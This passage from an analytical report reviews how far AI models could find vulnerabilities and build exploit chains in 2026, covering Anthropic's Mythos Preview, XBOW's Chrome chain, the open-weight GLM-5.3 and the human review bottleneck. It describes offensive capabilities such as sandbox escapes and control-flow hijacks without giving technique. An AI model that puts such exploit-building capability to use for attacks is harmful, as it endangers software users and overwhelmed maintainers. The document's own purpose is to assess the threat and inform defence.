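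Anthropic says the work needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". This is a looser description than "fully autonomous", the term Carlini and colleagues used for some results in April. As The Hacker News points out, Anthropic doesn't say what people did at each step, so outsiders can't check how much of each chain the model built alone. "Little" involvement could mean restarting a crashed run. It could also mean telling the model which of two bugs to pursue, and that might matter more than hours of routine supervision.

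Outsiders can check the flaws. Google and Apple credit Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes, but the public record of the Windows flaw lists no finder. Microsoft fixed that flaw in April, the month in which Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic reported the flaw before the fix, as it says it did with all the flaws, at least some of the work behind the October announcement was about six months old, and forecasters who date the model's abilities by that announcement would be about half a year late.

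Anthropic also says it reported 62 flaws in Chrome that Google rated high or critical and had fixed by version 156. Thirteen were sandbox escapes. Chrome, at least, had many bugs to find, whereas one objection to Ptacek's forecast in March had been that well-isolated software might contain too few for agents to find. The 13 escapes no longer work against current Chrome, though, and nobody knows how many others remain.

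XBOW needed considerable human work to build its chain, but it gave a better account of that work than Anthropic gave of its own, and it used a model that others could buy. Anthropic reported much less human work but used a model that nobody outside the company could test. Neither company showed that an agent could build a chain against current Chrome from one instruction with no further help.

### How quickly other models caught up

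In May, Anthropic staff had expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available between late November 2026 and late May 2027. XBOW's chain suggests this happened sooner, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already public in August. An open-weight model is a clearer test, because its maker can't restrict it after release.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI based the newer figure on DeepSeek V4-Pro and on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

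Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on the bug-finding benchmark CyberGym, beating Anthropic's Fable 5. Exploit writing was a better test of whether GLM-5.3 had caught up, because CyberGym no longer separated the best models very well. The top CyberGym score had been below 20 percent at the start of 2025, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) puts it above 85 percent in 2026.

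On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published such a test in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They chose 100 tasks at random from an internal Anthropic benchmark and counted how often each model achieved a full control-flow hijack, in which the attacker decides what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a meaningful threshold and that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

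If each model had one trial per task, GLM-5.3 succeeded only four times and Mythos Preview six times, a difference that could easily be chance. Under the same assumption, a model that scored zero might still have some ability, because one with a true success rate of 3 percent would fail all 100 trials about 5 percent of the time. A control-flow hijack is also only part of a browser attack, because the attacker would still be inside the process sandbox. The result supports the claim that an open-weight model could do some of the same exploit work as Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show that the model could build a browser chain.

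Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so it had an interest in showing that a rival's open release was dangerous. Other testers reached compatible conclusions. Fasano and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing centre, judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The security research firm Irregular ran it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed 3 of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

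If GLM-5.3 counts as equivalent to Mythos Preview, the date forecast in May was almost three months too late, since Z.ai planned to release the weights in late August. In March, Ptacek had estimated that freely available Chinese models would need nine months to match the leading ones. That also looks too long by this measure, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in about five. But the leading models had improved in the meantime, so defenders with access to them still had an advantage over someone with GLM-5.3.

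In July, the security researcher Joshua Saxe had argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the open-weight models already mattered more. Saxe thought no single task held back most of the criminal economy, so attackers would gain more from private agents that helped with many tasks than from one exceptional exploit writer. Saxe expected attackers to manage teams of agents through the stages of an intrusion "between trips to the coffee machine". If Saxe is right, full chains could remain rare and expensive while attacks on ordinary companies became much more common.

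### Which tasks stayed with people

Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I*, online by mid-July, gives one of the more sceptical accounts of what models could do alone. In Calif's work on Chrome, it says, "the human is the captain and the AI is the steering wheel". Calif's researchers found AI very good at repetitive procedures but thought that reasoning and verification "still need human hands". They often struggled to keep the AI on course, and they tried to supply most of the ideas, direction and checking themselves.

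This was partly a choice about how to work, and a team that chooses to supply the ideas can't learn much about how a model would do without them. The word "still" also leaves open how long the arrangement would last. By September, Calif listed fewer human tasks in its description of the WeChat work: choosing the target and testing safely. Calif may have changed its mind, or WeChat may have been easier than Chrome.

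Verification can still require people, even though Heelan had argued that exploits are unusually easy to check automatically. A script can check whether a finished exploit opened Calculator, but it may not show why an earlier stage failed or whether the agent's theory of the bug is right. Dolan-Gavitt likewise lists challenging the agents' results among the researchers' jobs. That work should shrink as models get better at testing their own theories, so it is a less secure job than deciding what to attack.

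Choosing what to attack may remain a human task for longer, because it depends on what someone wants. A model can estimate which part of Chrome is weakest, but XBOW attacked Chrome because its staff had set themselves that challenge, and Calif wanted to draw attention to the dangers in messaging apps. Choosing a target takes little time, however, and a criminal can do it without knowing how to write exploits. If it became the only human task left, exploit developers would no longer be scarce specialists.

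Defenders had much more work than attackers that they could not hand over to AI, because an attacker who needs three working bugs can ignore the other candidates, while a defender has to sort through them. In the six months before October, Anthropic used its latest models to find more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software, but people were able to review only about 6,000 of them. Anthropic described the shortage of human reviewers as its bottleneck.

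The human part can take a long time, as it did with a set of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. According to a timeline that Willison republished, the security company Wiz used its own system and two public models to find the first flaw on August 19. Within two days it had confirmed attacks on two widely used website platforms. It reported the flaws on August 24, PHP's developers acknowledged them on September 21, and fixes became available on October 21. The day before, the flaws' identifiers leaked, and Calif, which had also reported them, mistakenly published a video of its attack. Other people quickly began building exploits.

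The time available for such work was also shrinking. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw attempts to exploit one flaw about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion. The maintainer of the file-copying tool rclone said the project had received more than 40 security reports in a month, compared with about 20 in its first ten years. According to Willison, about three-quarters contained something worth examining. These projects needed more human attention because AI had made bugs so much easier to find.

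Halvar Flake, a veteran vulnerability researcher, favoured reducing the amount of code that attackers can reach, which he called "the one thing that reliably works" (Constantin 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). Anthropic had asked Claude to look for opportunities to do this in 25 open-source projects. Removing a feature can eliminate bugs that nobody has found, so defenders don't have to find each one before attackers do. It would also leave fewer spare bugs for anyone building a chain. But users may miss the feature, so someone has to decide whether the extra safety justifies losing it.

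Willison quotes a September 28 statement by a member of OpenAI's agent security team, who wrote that it would be an understatement to say the staff were surprised by the "jump and suddenness" of the newest models' abilities. The writer was discussing incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion, and advised other organisations to prepare for sudden jumps. The staff's surprise is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of outsiders' confidence about which tasks will stay human.

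Logic bugs were another area where people seemed likely to keep an advantage. In a logic bug, a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should behave, often without crashing, so an automatic test may not notice. In January, the Hacker News user moyix had doubted that a simple script could recognise such bugs. On December 2, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reported a comparison of four ways of using language models to look for them, in which the simplest methods worked best. This result weakens the expectation, which Ptacek's friend at a large vendor had expressed in March, that specialists would still be needed to build elaborate tools for the agents. It doesn't show that models find logic bugs as reliably as memory corruption.
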